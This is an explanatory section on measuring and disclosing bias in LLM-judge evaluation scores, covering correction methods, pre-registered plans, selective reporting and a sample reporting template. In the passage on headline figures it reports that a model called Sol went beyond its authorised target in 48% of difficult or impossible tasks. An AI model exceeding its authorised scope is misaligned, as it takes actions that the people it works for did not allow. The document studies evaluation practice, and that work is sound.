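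People who are told about a bias may still not correct for it enough. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people guessed the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had examined it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the guess was high. People who learned about this incentive discounted the advice, but not by enough, partly because advisers exaggerated more when they knew the incentive had been disclosed. In 2011 the same researchers reported that showing people biased and unbiased advice side by side might help.

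These findings apply only partly to evaluations. The people in the 2005 experiment knew that the advice was probably too high, but not by how much, so they resembled readers who know only the direction of a bias. If error rates are published, readers with the time and skill can calculate the adjustment instead of guessing. Disclosing a grader's bias also doesn't make the grader exaggerate, though an evaluator might take less care over a problem after disclosing it.

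METR's report on Sol discloses that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the text. METR says both sides understood the review to cover only confidential information, and that the review didn't change the report's conclusions or tone. But it adds that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on non-public information, so the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Readers learn about a possible source of bias but can't calculate its effect.

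### When disclosure is the better choice

Correction can add more error than it removes. Suppose the grader from the worked example scores a model that is right 70% of the time. The expected pass rate is 72%, two points too high. With 1,000 answers, the raw score's typical error is about 2.5 points from bias and random error combined. The Rogan–Gladen correction, based on 100 correct and 100 wrong answers, has a standard error of 4.8 points. PPI++, with 200 randomly chosen labels, has a standard error of 2.7 points, so neither method improves on the raw score.

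The evaluator doesn't know the true accuracy, so they can't be sure the bias is this small. A corrected score of 70% would have an interval of about 61% to 79%, so the raw score of 72% could be anywhere from 11 points too high to 7 points too low. Publishing the raw score with the error counts lets readers see this range and redo the correction when better labels become available.

Some biases are too small to matter. Dubois and colleagues, of the UK AI Security Institute, suggest defining a range of negligible effects around zero, commonly from −0.18 to +0.18 in log-odds. If the whole interval for the difference between two graders lies inside that range, the evaluator can treat them as equivalent. Near an even split, however, 0.18 is about 4.5 percentage points, which is enough to change the order of two similar models. The evaluator should therefore base the range on the decision the score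 will support.

More labels can't resolve a disagreement over the reference standard itself. Suppose one panel of experts accepts 100 of the 200 labelled answers and an equally qualified panel accepts 116. The corrected score is 50% by the first panel's standard and 58% by the second's. Larger samples would make each figure more precise but wouldn't remove the difference between them. Unless the evaluator has a reason to prefer one standard, publishing both figures is more informative than averaging them.

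The last argument for disclosure is that evaluators can choose whichever correction gives the model the highest score. Suppose an evaluator calculates both the Rogan–Gladen estimate and the plain human-label estimate in the worked example, then reports the higher one. Each estimate is right on average, with standard errors of 5.2 and 3.5 points, but the higher of the two is about 2.5 points too high on average. The excess grows as the evaluator tries more methods.

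Lash, Ahern and colleagues (2021) warn in *Bias Analysis Gone Bad* that epidemiologists' unfamiliarity with bias analysis leaves room for misuse, which they think is usually unintentional. But evaluators who leave scores uncorrected can still choose favorable results. TNW cites two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who use the word "benchmaxxing" for rerunning evaluations under different conditions until the score improves, which an evaluator can do with raw scores.

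### Fixing the method and publishing both scores

An evaluator can limit this freedom by choosing the method before seeing any scores. The plan should include the target quantity, who will label the answers, the sample size and the correction formula. It should also cover what the evaluator will do if the correction is too imprecise. For instance, the evaluator might commit to using PPI++ if its margin of error is below seven points and otherwise publishing the raw score with a range. The plan is more convincing if outsiders can check its date.

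A plan prevents the evaluator from picking the best-looking result, but the planned method can still be wrong. For example, an evaluator who planned to use one model's error rates for another might discover that the grader treats the two models' answers differently. The evaluator should be free to change the method, as long as they explain the change and also publish the result from the planned method.

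Publishing the raw and corrected scores together shows readers how much the correction changes the result. They can largely ignore the details of a correction that moves the score by one point, but should look more closely at one that moves it by ten. The 2011 experiment also suggests that people judge a biased figure better when they can compare it with an unbiased one.

Readers may repeat whichever number they prefer, as happened with Astra. The evaluator should therefore identify one score as the main result and keep its conditions next to the number, for example "62.7% (Standard harness)". A note elsewhere on the page is easier to lose. The notes on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describe both harnesses, but someone who copies only a score will omit that information.

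Later changes need a record as well. TNW reports that *Fortune* compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post for Astra and found that five figures had changed. The hallucination rate listed for Astra went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI told *Fortune* that scores routinely change in the last hours before a launch, and proposed that companies explain what changed whenever they revise a published figure.

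### What evaluators report now

Research papers commonly do more than name a grader's bias but stop short of giving its size. According to Arawjo, researchers typically report how well the grader agrees with a small human-scored sample, then run their statistics on the grader's raw scores. He found only ten results for "prediction-powered inference" in a full-text search of the library of the ACM, a large computing society. None of the LLM evaluation tools he reviewed helps users combine a grader's scores with a smaller set of human labels.

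Official requirements leave evaluators much discretion. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them with standardised, state-of-the-art protocols, but El Filali and Bedar note that it gives little detail about what this involves. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework calls for documented test sets, metrics and tools, but does not define what counts as sufficient evaluation. Arawjo cites newer proposed guidelines from NIST and the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which call for confidence intervals and "error mitigation" for LLM graders. He finds that such calls often do not recommend particular methods.

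Developers' headline figures are hard to interpret without the grader's error rates. In its launch post for Astra, OpenAI reports a test of whether a model goes beyond its intended scope when a task is difficult or impossible. Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, and Astra did so 0% of the time. The 0% is more reassuring if there were many attempts and the grader catches most violations. If there were 50 attempts and the grader caught every violation, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%, or about 12% if the grader caught only half of them.

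Reuel and Hardy looked for such details about another Astra evaluation, an internal hallucination benchmark. They told *Fortune* that the system card, the document in which OpenAI describes its tests, had "barely any details about the evaluation" and omitted the number of test items. Without that number, readers can't calculate even the random error. They criticized only one benchmark in one system card, so this doesn't show how developers generally report evaluations.

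### A reporting template

The template below covers the same topics as Fiedler's checklist and adds the test conditions, the remaining biases and the evaluator's independence. The sample entries use this section's worked example, with invented details. An evaluator who decides not to correct the score should give the reason under "Correction" and report the raw score or a range as the main result.

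| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Target quantity | Share of the model's answers that a panel of three support specialists would accept |
| Tested model and conditions | Model A, September version; high reasoning effort, no web access |
| Grader | One LLM, same version throughout; full prompt in the appendix |
| Raw score | 600 passes out of 1,000 answers: 60% ± 3.0 points |
| Trusted labels | 200 more answers from the same model, a random sample; majority verdict of the panel |
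| Grader's errors on this model | Passed 90 of 100 correct answers and 30 of 100 wrong ones; Youden's J = 0.60 ± 0.11 |
| Correction | PPI++; plan dated before grading began; no changes to the plan |
| Corrected score (main result) | 50% ± 5.7 points, including random error in the test answers and the labelled sample |
| Result under other assumptions | 58% by the standard of a second, more lenient panel |
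| Remaining biases | Possible preference for confident wording, shared by the grader and the panel; size unknown, probably raises the score |
| Conclusion | Model A falls short of the 70% requirement by either panel's standard |
| Available data | Verdict, label, length and topic for each labelled answer; verdict, length and topic for the rest; no question text |
| Independence | The developer paid for the evaluation and checked the report for confidential details, with no power to change the conclusions |
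| Changes since publication | None |
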